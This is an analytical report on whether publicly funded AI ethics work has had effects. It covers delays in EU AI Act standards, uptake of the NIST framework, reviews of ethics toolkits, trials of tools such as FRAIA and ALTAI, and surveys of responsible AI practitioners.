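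According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC and its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. EU grants therefore helped consumers be represented while the standard was being written. But a quality management standard mostly governs how a company organises its work. Like ethics by design, it lets the company decide how large a gap in results between men and women is acceptable.

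The rest of the standards are late. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) records that the two bodies agreed that October to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The participants whom the EU funds for balance are most at risk of being left out, since a small group has fewer seats.

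The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the slow preparation of standards as one reason that complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and similar systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

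The requirements for high-risk systems, the HLEG's clearest contribution to the Act, do not yet apply. Companies may be changing their software in preparation, but evaluators can't yet measure the effect of enforcement. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, though few EU authorities were running such systems on a large scale. Anyone who wants to compare hiring software before and after the requirements apply still has about a year to collect the earlier data.

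### The American risk framework

The most influential text of this kind in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 after Congress told it to produce one. The framework is voluntary and groups the work into four functions: setting up responsibility for AI risks (govern), working out the context and possible harms (map), testing for them (measure) and acting on the results (manage).

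NIST's staff drafted the framework with help from public workshops and comments. Academics with government grants took part, but the framework, like the HLEG's guidelines, is not the output of a research project. It entered other texts more easily than a project's work would have, because lawmakers could cite a federal agency without judging the quality of a consortium's work. The Council of Europe also names it as a framework that HUDERIA should be compatible with.

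Some states have used NIST's framework to give companies legal protection. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, allowed a company to defend itself against a claim if it had found and fixed the violation and was following the framework or a comparable one. Lawmakers postponed the law's start date the following year, so it doesn't show how companies respond to such a protection. In Texas, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since January 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's companion guide for generative AI or another recognised framework.

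These laws work somewhat like the EU's presumption of conformity. The guide stays voluntary, but a company that ignores it gives up a legal advantage. That incentive came from a legislature, not from the guide's merits.

The arrangement also ties state law to federal politics. Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guide. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST rewrites its guidance on bias, the standard of care that protects a company in Texas will change without a vote in the state legislature.

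## How many ethics toolkits have been tested or used

Few funded projects get as far as a law or a technical standard. Many more produce an ethics toolkit, which can be a checklist, guide, set of cards, assessment form or software package for finding and reducing ethical problems in an AI system. Several research teams have each collected and graded dozens or hundreds of toolkits. Their samples mix publicly funded toolkits with those of companies and charities, so the results are only indirect evidence about public projects.

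### What the OECD catalogue counts

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, one of the largest lists, had 939 entries on 31 July 2025, down from more than 1,000 after the OECD withdrew some in a twice-yearly review, according to RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025). The total has changed since then. The OECD added at least 20 entries between 12 October and 12 November 2026, and it removes any entry that goes two years without an update.

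Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD. Staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the OECD states in a disclaimer that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools themselves, so the check presumably covers the description and not whether the tool works. A program also collects AI software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, if the software ranks in the top 10% for popularity. ChatGPT then fills in some of the labels, which the OECD says are later reviewed. Popularity with developers is some evidence of use, but it doesn't show that the software made any system fairer.

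The catalogue is also a poor way to count ethics toolkits, because the OECD defines a tool very broadly. The entries it added in June 2026 include software that spots unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, a test of how well AI agents manage customer relationships, and one of Amazon's AI models.

### A review of 226 tools

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked whether the makers of responsible AI tools had tested them. They searched two academic databases for combinations of terms such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing", and kept the top 100 results for each. After removing duplicates they had 1,313 papers, to which they added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. Dropping papers on unrelated subjects, such as the use of AI in financial auditing, left 416.

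The final set had 226 tools. Each had to come with a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and make clear who should use it or at what stage. The team excluded statements of principle, tools for a single type of model, and tools for governments or policymakers. The last exclusion matters here because publicly funded projects often write for officials.

Kuehnert and colleagues counted a tool as validated if its documentation contained any check of usability or effectiveness, including a hypothetical case study, experimental results, a pilot or a report of real use. Even by this generous standard, only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) were validated. The paper gives the number of unvalidated tools as 151, which must be an error, because 226 minus 82 is 144, and 144 matches the paper's figure of 63.7%.

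The 36.3% figure includes tools checked for usability as well as tools checked for effectiveness. The share checked for effectiveness must be lower, probably much lower, because many of the checks were hypothetical case studies, in which a tool's makers describe how somebody might use it. Model Cards, a widely known template for summarising an AI model's purpose and performance, counts as validated based on two such case studies. Later research found that its emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

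Kuehnert and colleagues did not count tests that other researchers published later, so the figure could also understate what is known about these tools. They suspect that busy companies seldom look for such tests, which seems right.

Developers are among the intended users of 78% of the 82 validated tools, while affected communities are among the intended users of only eight (9.8%). Only 14 tools help with the earliest decision, whether an AI system is worth building. Public bodies did reasonably well on breadth. Only two of the validated tools cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch, one from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and the other from Microsoft. The validated tools also include ALTAI, the questionnaire from the EU's expert group.

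### Usability and effectiveness

A tool is usable if its intended users can easily work with it, and effective if using it causes the intended change. Suppose the developers at a recruitment firm can install a bias-testing package in ten minutes and read its charts correctly. The package is usable, but it has no effect if the firm then sells the same model because nobody on the team has the authority to delay it.

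Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) showed in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* how rarely toolkit makers study effectiveness. The problem is older than AI ethics. Software design researchers had already complained that journals and conferences expected a usability experiment, however flawed, and had pointed out that a tool can be easy to use without being useful.

Berman and colleagues found 243 tools, ruled out about 100 as unsuitable or unavailable, and picked 27 for close study. They chose the 27 for variety, so their results are not estimates for all toolkits. They also tried to pick widely adopted tools and accepted evidence of use as weak as academic citations, but they still found none for seven of the 27.

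They then read 37 publications describing tests of the 27 tools. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and two of those reported "initial effectiveness", one in a university classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The rest mostly studied whether people could use the tool as its designers intended. In a typical test, a volunteer worked alone through an exercise on a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994, and talked to a researcher about it. Such tests are a sensible way to improve a tool, but they don't show what happens when the user has a manager, a deadline and colleagues who disagree.

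Making an ethics tool easier to use can also make it less effective. Designers often want a tool to fit into developers' existing routines with little or no extra code. But a tool may fit in easily because it leaves those routines unchanged, and people build ethics tools because they think the routines are inadequate. According to one publication that compared an automated tool with an interactive one, automation saved time but could leave users with a poorer understanding of their model.

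Berman and colleagues recommend that an effectiveness test start from a theory of change, a list of the steps by which the tool should achieve its result. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. The people who create a dataset record its relevant features, developers read the form before choosing data, and they then train models only on suitable data. An evaluator could measure each step by counting how many datasets have a complete form, how many developers open it before training, and how many models are trained on unsuitable data. If most datasets have a complete form but few developers open it, the tool is failing because developers don't read the form, rather than because the form is faulty.

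The evaluator would also need a comparison with teams that lack the form, ideally chosen at random. This comparison is easy to make in a laboratory test, but it is artificial. A long study in several companies is more realistic, but it is much harder to rule out other influences, such as a shortage of alternative datasets. Berman and colleagues add that the field has no agreed measures of success, and that toolkit makers are usually short of money and access to companies.

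The study covered only public documents, so it could not count private company tests. Most of its sample (15 of the 27 tools) came from industry, where such tests are most likely. Publicly funded teams generally have less reason to hide a good result, so apart from a few trials inside organisations, the lack of published evidence for their toolkits probably means that nobody has tested them.

### Toolkits for small firms

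*Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Crockett, Colyer and colleagues, 2021) ranked toolkits by how well they would suit small and medium-sized firms. The team, from Manchester Metropolitan University, found 77 toolkits published between 2017 and July 2021. At least two experts scored each one from 0 to 2 on 33 criteria, including ethical principles, stages of development and practical matters such as training.

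The toolkits did worst on the practical criteria. The experts found no worked example or case study for 69% of them, and no training material, such as step-by-step instructions, for 83%. For 90%, they found almost no evidence that any small firm had adopted the toolkit. A Microsoft toolkit ranked first and the British government's Data Ethics Framework second, but neither had worked examples. Toolkits ranked high mostly for their breadth, so a high rank does not mean that a toolkit is effective.

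Crockett and colleagues got the 90% figure by reading the toolkits and their websites, not by asking firms. They acknowledge that this method would miss a firm that used a toolkit without telling its makers. However, what they heard from small firms is consistent with the figure. They ran workshops for firms in the Greater Manchester AI Foundry, a £3 million programme with EU regional funding that helps local businesses develop AI. One data scientist had not known that some of the official guidance existed. Participants called the data protection regulator's guidance long and complicated, and wanted training or free consultancy.

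Firms that had joined an AI programme and attended a workshop on AI ethics liked consequence scanning, an exercise in which a team lists a product's possible harms before building it. A session can take as little as 90 minutes, but the firms said that whether they would use such tools depended on having the staff and time. Because they had taken part in the programme and workshop, they were probably more interested than most firms.

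In one of the few documented cases of a small firm using a toolkit, the company behind an AI assistant called Loomi used an ethics framework from Digital Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre in Britain. The company used the framework to reposition its product, with ethics as a selling point. This shows uptake of a publicly supported toolkit, but it counts as impact only if the framework also changed the assistant.

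### Power inside organisations

Even a firm with plenty of time and training might find that a toolkit does not help with its hardest problem. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed what users of 27 toolkits are meant to do. They chose the 27 from 57 candidates, selecting toolkits with some sign of use. Technology companies made 16 of the 27, and most of the 27 were for technical staff such as developers and data scientists.

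These toolkits often described fairness as a social problem that requires many points of view, but the tasks they set were mostly technical ones for individual developers or machine learning teams, such as running statistical tests on a model. They also urged users to consult the people a system affects, but seldom explained how to find those people or what to do if they objected. One toolkit for governments says that community engagement should be "power-aware" but offers no strategy for achieving this.

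The developer at the recruitment firm runs a bias test and finds that the model rejects too many older applicants, but the sales director wants to launch on Monday. She knows how to run the test, but she has no rule that a failed test stops the launch and no senior person who will back her. Wong and colleagues found almost no guidance on such conflicts in ethics toolkits, and recommended that toolkit designers treat ethics as a matter for collective action.

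The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is one exception. It gives community groups questions to ask officials and software suppliers, so it doesn't depend on a developer's standing in the company. The analysis is also limited because Wong and colleagues studied what the toolkits contain, not how people use them. A company with a strong ethics committee could supply the authority that a toolkit lacks, but a better-designed checklist probably won't make up for not having such a committee.

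### Why demand is weak

The white paper from RAi UK, which itself funds toolkits, finds little evidence that any of the tools in the OECD catalogue are widely used. It concludes that most current toolkits are not driven by demand. Toolkit developers often write them to advance responsible AI, with little input from the intended users.

These conclusions come from an online workshop held on 10 April 2025. The paper lists 28 contributors, most of them from universities, research institutes and public bodies, so the reasons given for why people don't use toolkits came from people who make them. Those reasons are informed and plausible, but a workshop can't show how common each one is or which matters most.

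Several of their reasons concern outside pressure. Companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a law clearly requires a change or their reputation is at risk, and they have seen little enforcement. They also hesitate to invest in a toolkit that new rules could make obsolete. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, which gives companies a reason to wait longer.

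Companies also face many similar toolkits with no common measure for comparing them, and often can't see how to fit one into the way they already manage projects. Small firms find it hard to justify the cost. There is too little evidence that toolkits work, and companies want that evidence before they adopt one, but researchers can't collect it until companies do.

The contributors asked whether promoting the existing toolkits would be enough. The Manchester workshops suggest that it wouldn't, because firms that had just learned about several toolkits still doubted that they could spare the time. Some companies evidently care enough to pay for help, since a British government count in 2024 found 524 firms supplying AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are reliable and comply with the rules. A free toolkit from a university has to compete with these services and with tools made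 by companies, which are also gaining users.

### When the grant ends

RAi UK said the criticism that toolkit makers ignore their users did not apply to two of its own projects. One was the Transparency Regulation Toolkit, which helps firms with fewer than 250 employees meet British and EU rules on disclosing their use of AI. Researchers at the universities of Bristol and Antwerp developed it and held workshops in both cities with developers, policymakers and representatives of small firms. They had planned separate British and EU toolkits but merged them because British companies often have to comply with EU rules too.

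The researchers had to make the toolkit simple enough for a small firm, although the law behind it was complicated and often ambiguous. They wrote a short set of questions and recommended actions, with a longer report for readers who wanted detail. They also added a stage at which firms decide what transparency means for them, since customers and regulators need different information. One organisation that tried the toolkit told them it "structures the issues surrounding transparency very well", which is good evidence of usability.

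The team could not keep the toolkit up to date, because the law and the technology kept changing and it lacked the capacity for continuous revision. RAi UK's *Transparency Regulation Toolkits for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the funder's page on the project, dates the project from March to July 2025 and lists version 1.1 of the toolkit, from March 2025. The EU has since postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI, so any toolkit from early 2025 that gave the original deadlines would now mislead its readers.

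The team approached potential partners about maintaining the toolkit or turning it into software. One idea was an AI system that would adapt the guidance to each company, which the team hoped to test with 20 to 30 small firms. Another was a tool for good practice in AI development, designed with a consultancy. Both depended on new funding, and someone would still have to keep the software's legal information current.

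Good consultation at the start was therefore not enough. France's Confiance.ai programme had an advantage because an association that includes large manufacturers took over its tools. Small firms are unlikely to form such an association, so a toolkit for them probably needs a permanent home, such as a regulator or trade body, before the grant runs out.

Toolkits that go out of date quickly are also harder to test. A year-long trial with companies works best if the tool stays the same, but a legal toolkit left unchanged for a year may be wrong by the end. Evaluators could avoid this problem by testing the parts that change slowly, such as the stage at which a firm decides who needs to know what. Somebody would still need to check the list of deadlines every few months.

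## Trials of ethics tools inside organisations

Researchers have studied practitioners in general far more often than they have watched people use an ethics tool at work or asked them about it afterwards. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners in general.

People in these trials may like a tool, may use it to discuss problems they had overlooked, and may change an AI system as a result. Reports of trials often do not distinguish between these results. For example, developers at a recruitment firm might spend an hour with a pack of ethics cards, enjoy it and ask for another session. They might also notice for the first time that their software marks down people who took time off to raise children. Neither result helps applicants until the firm changes the software.

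### Enthusiasm and discussion

RAi UK funded a trial of a pack of cards at Kainos, a company with nearly 3,000 employees that builds software for clients. The cards, which researchers had developed with earlier British public funding, covered 16 aspects of responsible innovation, with questions to discuss and actions to consider. According to *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards*, a conference poster, the first researchers and doctoral students to use them raised issues they had not considered before.

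Eight delivery managers, who run projects for the company's clients, took part. *RAKE*, the project page of the funder, RAi UK, describes four months of work with them. After a survey and some introductory workshops, the managers used the cards with their teams and clients for eight weeks, then answered a second survey. Procter and Portillo's *Responsible Innovation into action* explains that the managers also filled in a short anonymous form each week about the concerns the cards had raised, any action the team had taken, and what had worked well or badly.

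The managers liked the cards. One wrote that they "helped us provide a framework for a sensitive discussion", and others said the sessions brought their teams closer together. The main complaint was that the sessions needed protected time. RAi UK adds that people were unsure how clients would react and found it hard to identify everyone with a stake in a product.

The evidence of changed software is much thinner. In RAi UK's *Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange* (2025), a set of slides on the trial, one manager reports that "decisions were made on next steps for each of the items", but the slides don't include a count of changes. The researchers could probably have produced one, since eight managers could have returned up to 64 weekly forms, each with a question about action. The forms were anonymous, though, so nobody could have checked the answers against a project's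 design records.

The trial also had limited room to show an effect, because Kainos's executives already favoured responsible innovation and some managers found that their existing processes matched the cards well. A company new to the subject might have changed more, or refused to take part.

The most promising result came later, when Kainos ran internal workshops on fitting the cards into how its teams build products. RAi UK reports that this is contributing to a new way of working. If Kainos's teams now follow it, the project has changed an organisation's practice, which is impact in the strict sense. An evaluator could check this fairly easily by reading the new procedure and a few project files.

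The Dutch interior ministry tested a more demanding tool in more organisations. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a long questionnaire, for the ministry in 2021. Staff at a public body use it to weigh an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on people's rights before deciding whether to use, modify or drop it. The ministry later paid for fifteen pilots, most of them in 2023, which Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe in *FRAIA in action*. The participants included seven municipalities, two provinces and the tax administration.

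Straatman and colleagues report that participants who had doubted the value of the exercise were "always positively surprised afterwards". They enjoyed hearing from colleagues in other jobs and said they understood better why fundamental rights mattered, but they found the process slow at times and did not always know when an answer was good enough. The ministry had wanted feedback on people's impressions, possible improvements, how the sessions were run and plans for future use. Its list of topics did not include whether anyone had changed an algorithm.

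Utrecht University guided eight of the fifteen pilots, so the tool's developers were also collecting opinions about it. A later journal article by the Utrecht group involved, Data School (2025), covers the same pilots and so adds little independent evidence. The evidence of uptake is better. According to slides that the Council of Europe published in July 2024, more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made the assessment a standard step for their high- and medium-risk algorithms, and two ministries had pushed them to do so.

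### What people write on the forms

Completed forms are stronger evidence than opinions because an evaluator can read them. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year neuroscience programme that received more than €400 million from the EU, ran one of the few large tests of ALTAI, the questionnaire from the EU's expert group. In January 2021 the EU's ethics reviewers required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness, and referred it to ALTAI. The project's ethics team turned the questionnaire into an online survey and sent it to every part of the programme that autumn.

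The team analysed 115 replies. In 75, the researchers said they did not work with AI, and another 26 said their AI was not "significant", meaning it would not interact with people in a way that could affect them or society. Only 14 went on to the ethical questions. ALTAI's usefulness therefore depended heavily on researchers judging for themselves whether their work needed scrutiny, and some were unsure what counted as AI.

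The 14 knew about the common concerns but often explained them away. Four said their training data might be biased or lack diversity, but one comment was that the biases came from the data's geographical origin and raised no issue of discrimination. Others thought their system was too far from being a product to worry about accessibility. When asked how ethics had entered the development of a system with no formal ethical process, one wrote "not at all". Researchers were clearer about technical safeguards, such as testing for accuracy after each change to the code.

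The ethics team concluded that ALTAI is good at listing possible problems but gives much less help with solving them or judging whether a solution is sufficient. ALTAI's instructions call for mixed teams to discuss the answers, but the researchers answered alone. The team expected other EU projects to take the same shortcut, which seems likely. The survey recorded what researchers said about their systems, so it could not show whether answering the questions led anyone to change those systems.

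Small firms have also struggled with ALTAI. RAi UK funded RAISE, a project to help small firms in Britain and Africa use generative AI responsibly. Participants in its workshops assessed ALTAI and Microsoft's impact assessment. RAISE's *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa* reports that they found such tools complex, technical and written for large corporations.

A Dutch evaluation from February 2026 looked more closely at the quality of the answers. The interior ministry commissioned Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, to examine completed FRAIA forms. They received ten forms from five organisations, graded all 570 answers (57 per form) as complete, sufficient or incomplete, and interviewed the organisations.

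Four of the ten forms were high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Blijden and colleagues checked whether each answer addressed the question and whether the form was consistent, but could not tell whether the answers were true. They also found that organisations too often answered from their own point of view and neglected the perspective of citizens an algorithm might affect.

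The same organisations supplied six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent. European data protection law has required such assessments for some uses of personal data since 2018, while few organisations had to complete a FRAIA. Privacy is a narrower subject than human rights, but legal pressure and longer practice probably also explain some of the difference in quality. If so, FRAIA forms may improve once the AI Act's postponed duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies.

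The assessment started a discussion about ethics in every organisation, including those that filled in the form poorly. The organisations said they had seldom or never held such discussions before. Blijden and colleagues therefore warn against judging the effect of the exercise by the paperwork.

The ministry invited dozens of organisations to send in forms, but only five did. These were probably the most interested in the subject or the most confident in their work, so the share of good forms across the Dutch government may well be lower than four in ten.

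### After the session

A discussion changes an AI system only if somebody acts on it later. The Data Ethics Canvas is a good case for studying whether people do, because it is popular and has been around since 2017. It is a single page of questions, in 15 bubbles, about a project's data, the people it affects and ways to limit harm. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, publishes it for free and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. *Brokering Ethics*, by Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, reports on 22 interviews with people who had used it, carried out in early 2025 with UKRI funding.

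Most people who bring the Canvas into an organisation are consultants, trainers and managers in middle or senior roles who already care about data ethics. Twelve of the 22 had used it to help other organisations, and seven worked for the Open Data Institute. They typically ran a workshop of one to three hours with the organisation's staff and rarely invited outsiders. The Institute's reputation helped them raise awkward questions. One said they could point colleagues to the Canvas to show that "We're not just making this stuff up".

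Nearly everyone thought the workshops helped a team spot ethical issues, but the follow-up was patchy. Facilitators often did not know whether the team had acted, or whether it had agreed on what to do. Worth and colleagues found no formal evaluation of change among the users. Several interviewees thought the workshops were too short to identify the necessary actions.

Some did describe effects. Two said the Canvas had stopped a project by showing it was too risky, and one added risks to a project's official list. Five said it had allowed a project to go ahead because the team saw ways to deal with the concerns. That could be good if the team carried out the safeguards, but otherwise the workshop mostly made a doubtful project look respectable.

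The two stopped projects would count as impact if the Canvas was the reason for stopping them. Nobody can check this, because Worth and colleagues did not ask for project details, so that people would speak freely. The interviewees were also recalling events from up to four years before, and as champions of the tool they had reason to remember its successes. Two of the three researchers work part-time at the Institute, which they acknowledge and which probably helped them find interviewees.

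Two organisations wrote their own versions of the Canvas and made follow-up compulsory, and one of them required teams to act on the concerns they identified. One experienced consultant said that public bodies and non-profits were more engaged in workshops but less likely than a highly engaged private company to build the tool into their routines.

In Greater Manchester, the AI Foundry offered firms eight three-hour workshops, then technical help from university staff in building an AI product. Crockett, Brophy and colleagues (2022) report in *From Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles to Practice* that 102 small firms had joined the workshops and 26 had gone on to the technical help. They put the budget at £6 million, double the figure in the earlier account of the programme.

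Fifty-two of the firms tried consequence scanning, the exercise in which a team lists a product's possible harms. They easily named good consequences but struggled to name bad ones, and most ran out of time before considering how to prevent the harms. In another exercise, firms wrote a very short science fiction story about their product. Ten firms answered a survey about the exercise, and most said they had enjoyed it and thought of new negative effects. Several were reluctant to read their stories aloud, perhaps because they had already put money into the product.

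Only two firms reached harms modelling, a Microsoft method that works through ten types of harm, such as loss of privacy or of economic opportunity. The university's analysts did most of the work, and the firms commented at meetings. Crockett and colleagues report that the exercise highlighted problems the analysts could sometimes work on during the rest of the project. This is the closest the Manchester team came to reporting a changed system, and they do not describe a particular change.

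The programme could also influence firms by requiring them to pass an ethical review before they received technical help. Firms and programme staff together filled in a risk form modelled on the proposed AI Act, and a panel from four universities decided whether to approve the help. Nine of the first 18 products were high-risk, so their makers had to answer further questions on topics such as data quality and human oversight. None was in the prohibited category, but staff would not have sent such a product to the panel. The figures therefore leave out any early successes in which a firm dropped a bad idea before the panel stage.

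### Experiments with a control group

None of these studies compared users of a tool with similar people who did not have it. Researchers have made that comparison mostly with individuals and invented situations. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

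This earlier experiment is useful because its conditions favoured the code. Participants had the code in mind, faced a clearly described dilemma and had no deadline or manager to worry about. But the result does not transfer directly to the tools above, because a code states general duties, whereas in a workshop or an impact assessment a team examines its own product together. The experiment could also have missed a small effect.

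*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a later online test of a card that sums up the risks and benefits of an AI system. One of the researchers had Horizon 2020 funding. The test, which involved 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public, measured how well the card informs people, so it can't show whether developers who read the card then change anything.

### What a convincing trial would need

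The missing study is a trial with working teams, a comparison group and a count of altered systems. It would need to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of teams would make a documented design change on ethical grounds within six months anyway, and a good tool would raise this to 40%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. They also usually set a 5% significance level, so that a useless tool would appear to make a difference only one time in twenty. The number of teams needed in each group, n, is then:

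n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and 0.3 is the average of the two rates. The result is just over 81, so the trial needs 82 teams in each group, or 164 in total. Most of the studies inside organisations were much smaller, and their researchers mainly measured other things.

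| Tool and setting | Public funder | Size | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation cards, Kainos | UKRI, through RAi UK | 8 managers in one company | Opinions, concerns raised and actions, from weekly forms |
| Data Ethics Canvas, various organisations | UKRI (for the study) | 22 interviewees | Recollections of use and its results |
| ALTAI, Human Brain Project | EU | 115 researchers, 14 with significant AI | Answers to the questionnaire |
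| Several toolkits, Greater Manchester | EU, in part | 102 firms in workshops, 2 in harms modelling | Opinions and staff observations |
| FRAIA pilots, Dutch government | Dutch interior ministry | 15 pilots | Opinions of participants |
| FRAIA forms, Dutch government | Dutch interior ministry | 10 forms from 5 organisations | Quality of the written answers |

A trial with eight teams in each group would be of little use. Even if the tool doubled the rate of design changes from 20% to 40%, the teams that had it would do no better than the others in about 27% of such trials. Small trials can detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 20% to 60%, for which 23 teams in each group would be enough.

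The trial would need more teams if several came from the same company, because colleagues share managers and swap ideas. Researchers would then have to assign whole companies to one group or the other, because otherwise teams with the tool would pass it to teams without it. With four teams per company and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teams in the same company, each group would need about 107 teams from 27 companies.

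The Manchester programme shows that such numbers are achievable. It aimed to support more than 170 firms over three years, and they joined in successive groups. The organisers could have chosen at random which firms did the ethics exercises first, then compared them with firms still waiting. But the programme expected only about 65 new products, so many firms would have had no system to change during the trial.

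To make the trial convincing, the researchers would also have to define a design change before starting, for instance as a change to the data, the model or the way people use its results, with a dated record of the reason. A new policy document would not count. Assessors who did not know which teams had the tool should then judge the records. Otherwise, people who hope the tool works will tend to assess its users more leniently.

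The comparison teams should also hold an ethics meeting of equal length, with a blank sheet of paper instead of the cards, so that the trial can separate the effect of the cards from that of the meeting. The Kainos managers valued protected time to talk, and an hour of discussion without cards might have achieved the same. The researchers should return after six months or a year to see whether the changes lasted, and measure error rates or rejection rates where they can.

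Recruiting companies may be the hardest part of a trial. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, emailed a survey about their ethics tool to 40 self-driving car companies and received nine replies, two of them incomplete. Answering a survey is a much smaller commitment than joining a trial that gives researchers access to design records. Even if companies agreed to a trial at the rate they replied to the survey, researchers would have to approach more than 700 to find 164.

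The Dutch ministry had similar trouble finding volunteers. It first offered the pilots only to municipalities and received too few applications. It then opened them to other public bodies but still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations were keen but short of staff. A government that makes an assessment compulsory doesn't depend on volunteers. It could introduce the requirement in stages, choose by lot which bodies start first, and collect the same design records from all of them.

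## What surveys and interviews of AI practitioners show

Researchers have run far more surveys and interviews with AI practitioners, the people who design, build and manage AI systems, than trials, because a company that would never open its design records to a trial may still let an engineer talk to a researcher for an hour. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 such studies in a paper published in August 2026. They found that responsible AI has become a familiar and increasingly organised part of the work at many companies, though it is usually badly resourced. The studies provide much less evidence on whether publicly funded projects contributed to this, because researchers have seldom asked practitioners who made the tools and rules they use.

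### How the reviewers chose the studies

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases for terms such as "responsible AI", "fairness" and "harm", combined with words such as "interview" and "survey". In broader databases such as PubMed, they read the first 300 results of each query. They then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that involved people who work on AI in industry. The earliest included paper dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025.

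Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which feature in 106 of the 161 papers and have 27 participants on average. Surveys feature in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and only two papers include a controlled experiment. These studies are good for learning how practitioners see their work, but they can seldom establish what caused a change in it. The evidence is also heavily Western. Participants from the United States appear in 130 papers, participants from Britain or elsewhere in Europe in 62, and participants from Asia in nine. Elsewhere the review puts the American share at about 38%, which does not fit 130 out of 161, though the United States leads on either figure.

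The review left out studies that covered only the public sector. This limits what it can show about publicly funded projects, because many of them write for police forces, hospitals and ministries. Even if every Dutch municipality used the FRAIA questionnaire, for example, the 161 papers in the review might not show it.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. One of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the 2020 report that introduced Fairlearn, a Microsoft package for testing fairness that the review describes as gaining users. Three of the nine also wrote the 2019 study that later researchers often use as a baseline. People this close to the subject know the literature well but have some interest in reporting progress. That interest makes their findings about barriers more trustworthy, since those findings are unflattering to large technology companies.

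### Awareness, jobs and routines

Deng and colleagues use "awareness" to mean recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to one's organisation, whether or not it is part of one's own job. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, people in a range of jobs say their employer cares about responsible AI.

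Responsible AI work has become more formal. In the early studies, developers typically tested for bias after a public embarrassment or because one determined colleague pushed for it, and they sometimes found problems by accident. Since 2023, researchers have more often found teams that follow a set procedure, and some of these teams look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what the system should do. Companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Good model documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

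Before 2022, researchers who wanted to study toolkits such as Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 or Google's What-If Tool often had to introduce them to participants, many of whom had never heard of them. Since 2023, many participants were already using such toolkits when they joined a study, and some had adapted them to their own products.

This trend is believable because many independent teams report it and because the existence of a new job title isn't a matter of opinion. Its size is unclear. Deng and colleagues describe what "many" practitioners do, but they do not estimate the share of companies or developers that use any tool. The samples have also changed, because researchers can now interview the fairness specialists that companies have hired. Jessie Smith and colleagues did this for a 2025 study, in which many of the specialists had built their own testing procedures. Comparing those specialists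 with the ordinary developers of 2019 would suggest a rise even if ordinary developers had not changed.

### The same questions and the same people

Researchers can get around the problem of changing samples either by asking a new group the old questions or by going back to the same people. Deng and colleagues cite one study of each kind.

In a 2019 survey, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues questioned 267 practitioners about fairness. Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, put questions from that survey to a new group and found that a larger share gave priority to fairness. Deng and colleagues, in their review, treat this as a sign of recent progress and date the result to 2024, the year of the journal issue. But Oldfield collected the answers in about 2021, within the period that the review describes as having low awareness, so they can't show what happened after 2022.

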